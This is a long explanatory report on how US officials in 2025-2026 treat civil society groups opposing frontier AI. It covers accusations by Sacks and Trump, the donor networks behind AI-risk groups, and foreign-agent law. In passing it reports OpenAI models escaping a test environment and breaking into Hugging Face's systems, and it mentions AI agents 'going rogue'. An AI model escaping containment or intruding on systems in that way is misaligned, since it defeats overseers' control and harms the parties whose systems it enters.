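# How governments treat civil society groups that challenge frontier AI development

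## Who challenges frontier AI, and what counts as government disfavour

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies lead that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The civil society actors who challenge it are a loose collection of researchers, advocates, lawyers and protesters outside the companies and government. They try to slow the work, put it under binding rules, or prevent it from concentrating power in a few hands. Some of them believe that governments treat them worse because of these aims. Testing that belief requires knowing who the groups are and defining bad treatment as something more than a government's refusal to do what they want.

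### The groups and what they ask for

Outside evaluators are independent research bodies that test AI systems or investigate incidents. The best known is METR, a nonprofit. Its founder, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, writes that part of its role is to check the arguments AI companies make for the safety of their own models, and that it had taken no payment from those companies for running evaluations. METR is funded by donations, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also belongs to a consortium under the US standards agency NIST and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. Evaluators like METR need access above all, which both companies and officials can withhold.

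Policy institutes write proposals and take them to officials. In late July 2026 the heads of two institutes, Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI, led a letter to the Trump administration about a security breach in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, the signers wanted an independent investigation, supported by outside auditors, and a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced systems. Other institutes ask for far more. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to propose a treaty that would ban large-scale AI training, restrict research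 and create an international body to monitor compliance.

Campaigns for a pause or slowdown take a similar demand to the public. PauseAI (2024) called for developers to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until they know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group wanted individual countries to start at once, but it argued that a global agreement was needed because no country would give up its advantage for long unless others stopped too. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a newer campaign that also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Protest groups share much of this program and differ mainly in method. Stop AI, active in San Francisco, seeks a permanent ban on AI that would surpass people, and its members have blocked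 the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Antitrust, democracy and watchdog groups worry chiefly about what large companies can do with their power, and many of them campaigned against technology companies long before anyone at those companies talked about superintelligence. In June 2026 more than 130 groups, including the union SEIU and the democracy group Common Cause, asked congressional leaders to reject a bill that, in their view, would stop states from regulating AI. According to Demand Progress' *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), the groups object because state laws are a check on the companies and the bill would remove it.

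Data-center opponents are mostly local. They object to the centers' electricity demand, their impact on utility bills and other effects on the neighborhood, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* reports. Memphis Community Against Pollution, for instance, has fought the gas turbines at xAI's site in that city. A resident with these concerns may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

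These groups sometimes act together. On July 31, 2026, more than forty organizations and ten individuals, most of them academics, asked Congress in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) to investigate the Hugging Face breach immediately. The signers included Tech Oversight Project, the Future of Life Institute, both policy institutes that had written to the administration, Memphis Community Against Pollution and several climate groups. They argued that voluntary commitments cannot compel a company to take part, set uniform standards or guarantee independent evaluation. They also asked Congress to consider binding safeguards while leaving states free to adopt stronger ones.

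FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* doubted that a Republican Congress would investigate on the advice of liberal-leaning organizations. Individual members of both parties did respond to the breach. A bipartisan pair in the House introduced a bill to require shutdown switches. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* records that a Republican and a Democrat jointly requested a briefing. On August 10 dozens of members demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on September 2 the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) announced that the answers fell short. A request for a briefing is much less than the inquiry the coalition wanted, but it is hard to call a snub.

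Groups that sign the same joint letter need to be considered separately when assessing government treatment, because each kind deals with a different part of the state. Protesters deal with the police, charities with the tax authority, and data-center opponents with county boards and utility commissions, where an AI evaluator may never appear. The possible motives for hostility also differ. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the likely evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. That suspicion has no obvious bearing on a neighborhood group in Tennessee. The treatment of one kind of group is therefore weak evidence of how another is treated. For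 example, a police file on someone who blocked a doorway reveals little about METR's standing with the Commerce Department.

### Four questions for telling disfavour from disappointment

Disfavour is treatment by a state body that is worse than comparable groups receive and that is due to the group's aims or views. The definition breaks down into four questions:

1. Did a state body act?
2. Did the act cost the group something, such as money, access, legal standing or liberty?
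3. Did the state treat comparable groups better?
4. Was the group's aim or view the reason?

Treatment counts as disfavour only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The third and fourth are the hardest to answer. A comparable group must resemble the first in size, legal form and conduct but have different aims. For a policy institute, that could be an industry-funded institute. Officials seldom record improper reasons, so an observer usually has to infer their reasons from timing, departures from normal procedure and what officials have said elsewhere.

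Three invented cases show how the questions work. Suppose a policy institute writes to a federal department to ask for a meeting and hears nothing. Silence can count as an act if the department had a practice of replying, and the institute loses one chance to persuade. The third question is whether the department treated the institute worse than others. If the department ignores most of its mail, the answer is no and the analysis stops. If it met every trade association that wrote in the same month, the answer is yes, but the reason is still unknown, since the official may have thought the trade associations more useful.

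Suppose an evaluator applies for a public research grant. Reviewers score the proposal below the cutoff and fund better ones, including one from another critic of the industry. This is not disfavour, even though the state acted and the evaluator went without the money. The winners were not comparable because their proposals were stronger, and the award to another critic counts against a political motive. It would be disfavour if the reviewers had scored the proposal above the cutoff and a political appointee had rejected it because of the applicant's published views.

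In the last case, a tax agency opens an audit of a charity six weeks after the charity publishes a report attacking a government AI contract. The first two answers are clearly yes, since an audit takes up staff time and incurs legal fees even when the agency finds nothing wrong. The rest depends on whether the agency picked the file by a routine formula that also caught groups with other views, and whether the person who picked it had read the report. Outsiders rarely know either. The six-week gap is suspicious, but gaps like this often occur by chance when an agency audits many charities. Until records or testimony settle those points, disfavour remains a reasonable allegation.

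AI developers can face government investigations too, so an investigation is not necessarily a sign of hostility to critics. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) lists the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees as possible sources of inquiries into AI developers.

The first question matters more than it may seem, because much of the pressure on these groups comes from companies. OpenAI, for example, subpoenaed nonprofits as a private litigant. It also set the terms on which outsiders could examine the Hugging Face breach. Casar complained to the company that "hand-picked investigators" had received six days of supervised access and could study only a limited period. Election money belongs in the same category. In April 2026, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026),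 from a coalition led by the Tech Oversight Project, urged several Democrats in Congress to reject the endorsement of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports overriding state AI laws. The coalition stressed the fund's connections to the Trump administration. Such connections do exist more generally, and The Straits Times notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc. in 2025. These connections might explain why an official acts against a critic, but they don't count as government action by themselves.

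Losing influence differs from being punished. In the spring of 2026 the White House drafted an order that gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and Trump's adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft, and that the final version allowed up to 30 days. Advocates of longer review did not get the policy they wanted, but every policy decision disappoints someone, and they lost no money or legal status. Exclusion counts as disfavour only when officials shut out one side because of its views while giving access to comparable groups. Even then, it is milder than an audit or a prosecution, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

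### American policy from 2023 to late 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. President Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and his administration dropped the reporting requirement (ABC News, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

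The administration then extended deregulation to state laws. Mondaq's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape The AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes the order of December 11, 2025, which directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules could stifle an industry in a race with China. Anyone who accepts that argument will see a campaign for state regulation as a danger to the country, even if the campaigners are sincere.

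The administration's stance changed in the spring. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws, a capability that alarmed some federal officials. Trump first shelved the resulting order because he said it might make American companies lose their lead. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the version he signed on June 2, which lets companies submit their most powerful models for government testing before release and does not authorize compulsory licensing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, stressed how far the order departed from earlier policy, while CyberScoop stressed how much weaker it was than the draft. Both are right, since the order was a large change from the administration's position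 in January 2025 but a retreat from the one in May.

By then some of the companies wanted more regulation than the government did. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests a commercial motive alongside the safety concern, since compulsory testing would favor large, well-funded firms. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, after more incidents of AI agents going rogue, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading firms to slow down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to give safety measures time to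 catch up, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta played down the danger, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Trump answered on September 14 with a series of posts. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, quotes his phrase "sick conspiracy" and reports that he grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation. On September 29, he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed an accord that recommends internal controls, a board committee to oversee safety, and outside auditors. Evaluators and policy institutes had been asking for similar independent scrutiny. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" the technology.

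The accord has no legal force, and Rozen and Alper (2026), in *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*, found no stated consequence for a company that ignores it. Advocates told them that Trump wanted to look responsive to voters without restricting the industry. Polling makes that plausible. In one poll cited by Eastland, taken before the November elections, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails. Still, the administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the Commerce Department's testing center, by then renamed CAISSI, had begun to report informally to the White House, which raised doubts about the center's independence. On December 3, the accord's signatories agreed to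 hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Within one autumn, the same president called the warnings a hoax and signed a remedy proposed by the people issuing them. A government may adopt an idea because events or voters force it to, and still dislike those who had the idea first. A furious post may also do its targets no harm. Amodei's case suggests that holding this view did not by itself decide how Trump treated a person. Trump rebuked him over the slowdown, then within weeks had him to dinner and called him "fantastic" in front of reporters. But Amodei runs a company that the White House needs, so he is a poor comparison for a nonprofit. A better test will be whom the companies hire as auditors, and whether officials object if they choose an evaluator with ties to effective altruism. Some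 of the likely candidates had already met with CAISI by the time Trump signed.

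## Public accusations by officials

Since late 2025, senior American officials have accused groups that criticize frontier AI of running a paid propaganda campaign, wanting censorship and helping China. Their stated reason is that they object to the groups' views and donors. It is harder to find out whether the accusations have harmed the groups.

### What Sacks, Trump and others said

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (the "AI czar"), wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of billionaires and nonprofits tied to effective altruism. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm, and that he attributed Americans'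 views to "propaganda money".

Sacks used the same survey more mildly at Davos in January 2026. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he feared a "fit of pessimism" and repeated the administration's case against state AI laws. Unlike the November post, which made an accusation about motives and money, this was an argument about policy, which any government is entitled to make.

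In March, Sacks singled out Humans First, a young campaign with organizers from both left and right that asks politicians to refuse money from large AI companies. While about 75 people attended one of its meetings in a Manhattan church, he shared an article attacking the group and called it "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that the post had over 21 million views. Musk shared it the next morning and called the article "troubling".

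Trump's own posts are broader. On August 31 he wrote that communities would oppose data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier" with the movement against them, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. His September 14 posts targeted critics of AI as well as opponents of data centers. He described the "SICK conspiracy" as "against AI and Data Centers" and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to "BEWARE!", as quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he promised that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop AI during his term.

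Trump named one critic, Amodei, and his boast of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" was about companies. The head of a nonprofit could not tell from the posts whether he counted her among the traitors. They were therefore a weaker attack on any one group than Sacks's post about Humans First, though perhaps more unsettling.

Trump said the opposition to data centers pleased China, but he rejected the idea that China was funding it when reporters asked him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*. Other Republicans went further. In May his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, spoke of "foreign-directed propaganda" against data centers. Halper's *Amid Data Center Protests*, a Washington Post report, found scant evidence for this. In June two Republican House committee chairmen, Brett Guthrie and Jason Smith, also pointed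 to China.

By September whole departments had joined in. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a series of official memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. In a memo that circulated in the White House the following week, the author accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a jab at its concern for animal welfare. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) identified the author only as a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House.

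Sacks had left his post by then, on March 26, shortly after the attack on Humans First, because he had used up the 130 days that a special government employee may serve. According to Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), he planned to concentrate on co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. His departure was not a rebuke, and he was using his phrase again in September. The main change was in who else was attacking AI-risk groups. In the winter the attacks had come largely from one adviser with a personal account. Six months later they came from the president, an under secretary and a department's official account, which makes them much easier to call the conduct of the state.

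### The case against the donors

The facts behind the accusation come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the organizations that warn about AI. She documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud. By her count, they had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one".

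Earlier reporting supported her. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published by Politico in 2023, found that Open Philanthropy's money paid for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that the majority leader had chosen to look into AI. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, took more than $15 million from the same funder that year and played a large part in drafting Biden's AI order. Some researchers who complained about this network spoke only anonymously because they feared losing its grants. To them, the donors held the power, and a government official who drew attention to it would have been helping them.

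The suspicion that safety rules favor the leading companies is older than OpenAI's call for mandatory testing. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico in 2023 that many in the movement think it safer to have "fewer players who are more carefully watched", and so don't much want to break up the industry. Vice President Vance voiced a similar suspicion on September 14, saying it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when frontier companies begged for regulation, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. On the same day Trump made a claim that is hard to reconcile with Vance's, writing that strong regulation would drive those companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

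Humans First is the best single example for the donor argument. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group, that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that the group's website didn't mention the founders. Other reporting supports much of this. One of the group's organizers told NBC News that the center had incubated it and given it a loan, and The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) also traced it to the center. People who thought Humans First had arisen spontaneously had a right to know about the center's role.

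Schachtel's further claim, that the purpose is censorship, is much less well supported. It depends on reading "safety" as a code word, but the campaign's main demand concerns political donations. His article also uses the phrase "censorship power play", but for the policy agenda of effective altruism in general, whereas Sacks applied it to one group. Joe Allen, the conservative writer whom Schachtel portrayed as the group's prize recruit, responded, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

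In October, the student-run Stanford Review extended the same method, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, to an open letter in which 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the government to slow automated AI development. The article looked into two nonprofits that had helped organize the letter and found old jobs, grants, political donations and an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such ties show that people know each other and share funders, but not that anyone planned the public reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and the people who signed the letter were paid by AI companies.

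The billion dollars also covers research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't measure a propaganda budget. Open Philanthropy has funded technical safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defense of effective altruism, told Roytburg that the landscape was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks made out, since the hundreds of entries on Weiss-Blatt's map include university labs and blogs that share a vocabulary without necessarily coordinating. He added that a risk doesn't become unreal because rich people believe in it. Sacks's own circle seems to have accepted that the risk is real. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a hostile review of the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, credits the hosts with repeatedly agreeing that the existential risk is real.

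### Whether the opposition is home-grown

Concentrated funding is a fair reason to demand disclosure. Sacks used it to argue for a larger claim, that donors had created the public's distrust. His survey doesn't prove this, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in each country.

Polling on data centers goes against both him and Trump. An August survey by the news site Heatmap, cited by The New Republic, found that 75% of the public opposed a data center in their community. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Trump's description of the backlash as a Democratic hoax with a September figure of 47% opposition among Republicans. On the day of the "backwards and poor" post, even Vance attributed 99% of the backlash to utility bills rather than a conspiracy, according to Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities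 Fighting Data Centers* (2026).

Local accounts fit that explanation. Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'* quotes Kyle Schmidt, who had voted for Trump three times before he rallied his neighbors against a data center, calling the foreign-plot story "gaslighting 101". Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a day of protest in the summer, when Union County residents who had been arguing their case at borough council meetings joined Humans First. Some progressives considering attending worried that the group was too conservative, though Schachtel had described it as a creation of the left.

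Fear of AI itself is a harder case. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a commentary by thezvi, a blogger who shares that fear, collects polls from the autumn of 2026. In one, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. The pollster David Shor found that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses were at least somewhat likely, and 64% thought the same of a threat to humanity's survival. In his figures, AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues by importance, but it had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. That week followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

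Such a sudden jump looks like a response to news, but a poll can't show where a belief came from. Donors have paid for years of work on human extinction, partly to make the idea familiar, and that work has probably helped do so. The donor argument is therefore stronger on extinction than on power bills and noise, which residents can dislike without any prompting. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that critics see the attacks on the movement as a distraction from this growing public concern.

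Anyone who discounts an opinion because of its funding should consider the industry's funding too. According to The Pulse of NH's *‘Let Data Reign’*, AI companies were spending millions for and against congressional candidates. The companies don't all back the same side. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which supports a political committee that the Stanford Review counts as part of the slowdown network, while Leading the Future is on the other side. In 2023 Hanson complained that technologists who disagreed with the effective altruists had no funding or organizations of their own, but that is no longer true.

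The accusers have financial interests of their own. Trump's 2026 disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology stocks, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* discusses a newspaper investigation that reported Sacks had helped shape policies that benefited many of his own investments. Sacks dismissed the investigation as a "nothing burger". Some of the sharpest criticism of Sacks came from the right. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies called him "a representative of Big Tech" and blamed him for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy.

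### How a label could become a cost

An official's insult does a group little harm until somebody acts on it. Such action would begin with a label that lets people treat hundreds of separate organizations as one. Sacks is on record using such a label, "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Allies then repeat the charge until it no longer depends on the person who made it. Schachtel's article reached Sacks, then Sacks's followers, then Musk's. The New York Post wrote of a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller of "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Repetition also introduces errors. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) attributed the line about shrimp to "a White House memo", although its author worked outside the White House. But officials didn't start all of this criticism. A biosecurity researcher was calling the movement a "cult" in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* two years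 before Sacks's post, and Democratic donors dislike the movement too.

Some accusations have been followed by letters asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence, though the accusations did not necessarily cause the letters. Congress will soon be a less promising place for such requests, but the Justice Department will still answer to Trump. Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the subpoena power, on January 3, 2027, and the lawmakers' plans collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) mostly concern technology companies.

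The last step is caution, when staff stop signing their names, donors look for less controversial causes, and partners avoid being associated with the group. The evidence for this step is thin and mixed. Some groups do ask for anonymity. The Center for AI Safety responded to the attack on Humans First by saying that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This looks like the center distancing itself from the effective altruism label, but it may have been the center's view all along. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch systems safety researcher, had already stopped calling his work "AI safety" by 2023 because he thought effective altruists had tainted the term.

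Others became more outspoken. Public Citizen's co-president answered Trump's August post the same day in the group's *Data Centers*, calling the build-out "a big grift". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, and he cited attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington in September to see one representative, about six came with questions.

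*AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who claimed that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence" at the White House. The source gave no reason. As a new campaign against AI money in politics, Humans First might have struggled to get a meeting even if Sacks had never heard of it.

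## Foreign-influence investigations and foreign-agent law

In the summer of 2026, Republicans in Congress twice asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign powers were behind American opposition to AI infrastructure. The two disclosure laws that would matter most in such an investigation are the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and Section 951 of the federal criminal code. Both concern a group's relationships with foreign parties, whatever its opinions, so a group can repeat Beijing's position word for word without breaking either law. But campaigning on a foreign donor's instructions without registering can violate FARA, even if most Americans support the cause.

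### What the two laws require

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938. It applies broadly to anyone who acts for a "foreign principal" to influence US policy or public opinion, among other things, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026). A group has to register only if it meets every element of the law's definition of a foreign agent and no exemption applies.

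The foreign principal can be a government, political party, company, foundation or private individual, whether or not it is friendly to the United States. An individual outside the country counts as foreign unless they are a US citizen whose permanent home is in the United States, so an American who has moved abroad permanently can also be a foreign principal.

The statute, as quoted by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq, also requires the group to act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of that principal. "Request" is the loosest of these terms. In a 1982 case about an Irish republican fundraising group, a federal appeals court placed "request" somewhere between a command and a plea, and gave weight to how specifically the foreign party had said what it wanted and from whom. A group can meet this test without a contract or any payment. The instruction can also come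 through an intermediary that a foreign principal controls or largely finances.

FARA's covered activities include trying to influence officials or the public on US policy, and raising or handing out money for the foreign principal. Mayer Brown's *US Justice Department Continues Focus on Criminal Enforcement of FARA* (2024) also lists public relations work, political consulting and representing the principal before federal agencies. Nearly everything a slowdown campaign does would qualify, so whether the law applies to such a group usually depends on whether somebody abroad is directing it.

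The law exempts lawyers' work in court, private nonpolitical trade, and academic or scientific work, but a research institute loses its exemption if it engages in political activity for its foreign principal. A group that lobbies for a private foreign client can often register under the ordinary lobbying law instead, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary. Willful failure to register carries up to five years in prison, and the department can also sue to force a group to register. A registered group may keep campaigning, but it must file regular public reports and be labeled a "foreign agent".

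Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. A private foundation cannot be the principal, and the agent must have agreed to work under the government's direction or control, so a request alone is not enough. But the activity doesn't have to be political. The maximum sentence is ten years. Another law firm's note on Mondaq says that these cases generally involve espionage-like conduct, information gathering or the procurement of technology, and that a FARA registration also serves as notice under Section 951. The reference site FARA.us says that people often mistake Section 951 cases for FARA cases.

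In February 2025, early in Trump's second term, the Justice Department promised to use both laws sparingly. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, limited criminal charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". She also disbanded a task force on foreign influence, partly to end "abuses of prosecutorial discretion", according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). An advocacy group that takes instructions from a foreign donor bears little resemblance to a spy ring, so under that policy it would be more likely to face questions from the department, legal bills and bad publicity than prosecution.

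### Two grants from abroad

Suppose a charity in Ohio campaigns for a slowdown in AI development, and a foundation in Denmark gives it $500,000 to spend as it likes. The foundation is a foreign principal, and the charity's lobbying and advertising are political activities. But the foundation hasn't ordered or requested any of them, so the charity has no duty to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), even if the foundation chose it because they agree about AI. This is less certain if the foundation supplies most of the charity's budget, because FARA's definition of an agent also covers people who work for an organization that a foreign principal finances "in major part", though they must still be acting for that principal or in its interests.

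A year later the foundation offers a second grant. This time it lists three state legislatures and two data-center sites, asks the charity to campaign there, and keeps the right to approve the advertisements. Even if the charity agreed with every choice, it would be acting at the foundation's request, and probably under its direction, so it would have to register unless an exemption applied. Section 951 still wouldn't apply, because the foundation isn't a government.

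Other facts would change the answer again:

| Fact | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| The charity wrote the campaign plan itself and the foundation agreed to fund it | Probably no duty to register, unless the foundation rewrote the plan first | Does not apply |
| The foundation pays only for technical research and has no say in the charity's advocacy | Probably no duty | Does not apply |
| The foundation chooses the targets, but the charity registers under the lobbying law | An exemption may apply, because the donor is private | Does not apply |
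| A foreign ministry gives the foundation the list of targets | Duty to register, and the lobbying exemption probably fails | Possible, if someone at the charity agreed to work under the ministry's direction or control |
| The charity picks the same targets as Chinese state media, with no contact | No duty | Does not apply |

Groups that work on AI risk have foreign donors. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest, is Estonian. An ordinary grant from him would resemble the first Danish grant. It would raise a FARA question only if he also chose what the recipient campaigned for.

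### The letters from Congress

On June 10, 2026, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, to request a "full investigation" of foreign efforts against the construction of American AI infrastructure (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He accepted that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources but claimed that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting those concerns. He named Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai who made his fortune in software and funds left-wing American nonprofits. Cotton also objected to a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on "the existential threat of AI", because two of the four speakers were affiliated with the Chinese government.

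Cotton's letter has only two footnotes, one to a Bitcoin Policy Institute report and one to a 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham. He noted that nobody in the network had faced FARA charges and gave this as a reason to investigate. A few days earlier, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had also asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, the committee leaders cited the institute's findings and wrote to the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs.

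Six House Republicans made a wider request on July 21. In the letter, from Rep. Gooden's office (2026), Lance Gooden of Texas and five colleagues named Singham and also the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party that they described as his network's political arm. They asked the department to investigate foreign-linked groups that break disclosure laws and to report to Congress on four matters:

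1. whether AI advocates properly disclose money connected to adversarial governments;
2. whether any organization that lobbies or advocates on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA;
3. whether nonprofits are hiding foreign influence;
4. whether federal agencies need to coordinate better.

Read on its own, the request about registration isn't limited to groups with foreign money. It would cover a think tank that wants tighter limits on chip sales to China as well as a socialist group that wants no limits. But neither letter names an outside evaluator, an AI policy institute or a campaign for a pause. The lawmakers were targeting data-center opponents and the far left, although Cotton's complaint about the Sanders panel shows how easily the same accusation can extend to people concerned about AI risk.

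### Foreign messages and foreign direction

The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, including AI, and acknowledges this interest in its report *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The report's author, Sam Lyman, wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and previously directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company. This background doesn't make his facts wrong, and others can check many of them in tax filings, published grant lists and press reports. The report's weaknesses are mostly in what he infers from those facts.

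Lyman begins by noting that Chinese state media have run English-language stories blaming data centers for American electricity prices, and that Russia's RT has promoted local bans. China subsidizes up to half of the energy costs of its own AI data centers. This hypocrisy suggests that Beijing would be glad to see American construction slow down. But these outlets publish under their own names, and residents who are angry about their utility bills don't become foreign agents because Chinese state media agree with them.

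The material on Singham is more substantial. Lyman cites a Fox News count that Singham channeled about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. He also cites the Times's finding that groups in Singham's network supplied roughly a quarter of the budget of Code Pink, an antiwar group whose co-founder, Jodie Evans, is Singham's wife. In January 2026 Code Pink published an article against data centers that singled out two Meta sites. The nonprofits share staff and office space and publish one another's work. This is evidence of a donor and a close-knit set of grantees who think alike, but not that any of them told another to oppose data centers. Much of the material Lyman quotes is about chip export controls instead.

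The claim that China pays for the network grew stronger as people repeated it. Lyman's evidence is an accusation by the Delhi police, who called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" in a charge sheet in their case against NewsClick, an Indian outlet in Singham's network. In his conclusion, however, Lyman describes the Chinese origin of the money as "judicially identified", and Cotton then told Blanche that "various investigations have found" it. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Singham denies working for or taking orders from any government or party and says he acts on his own beliefs.

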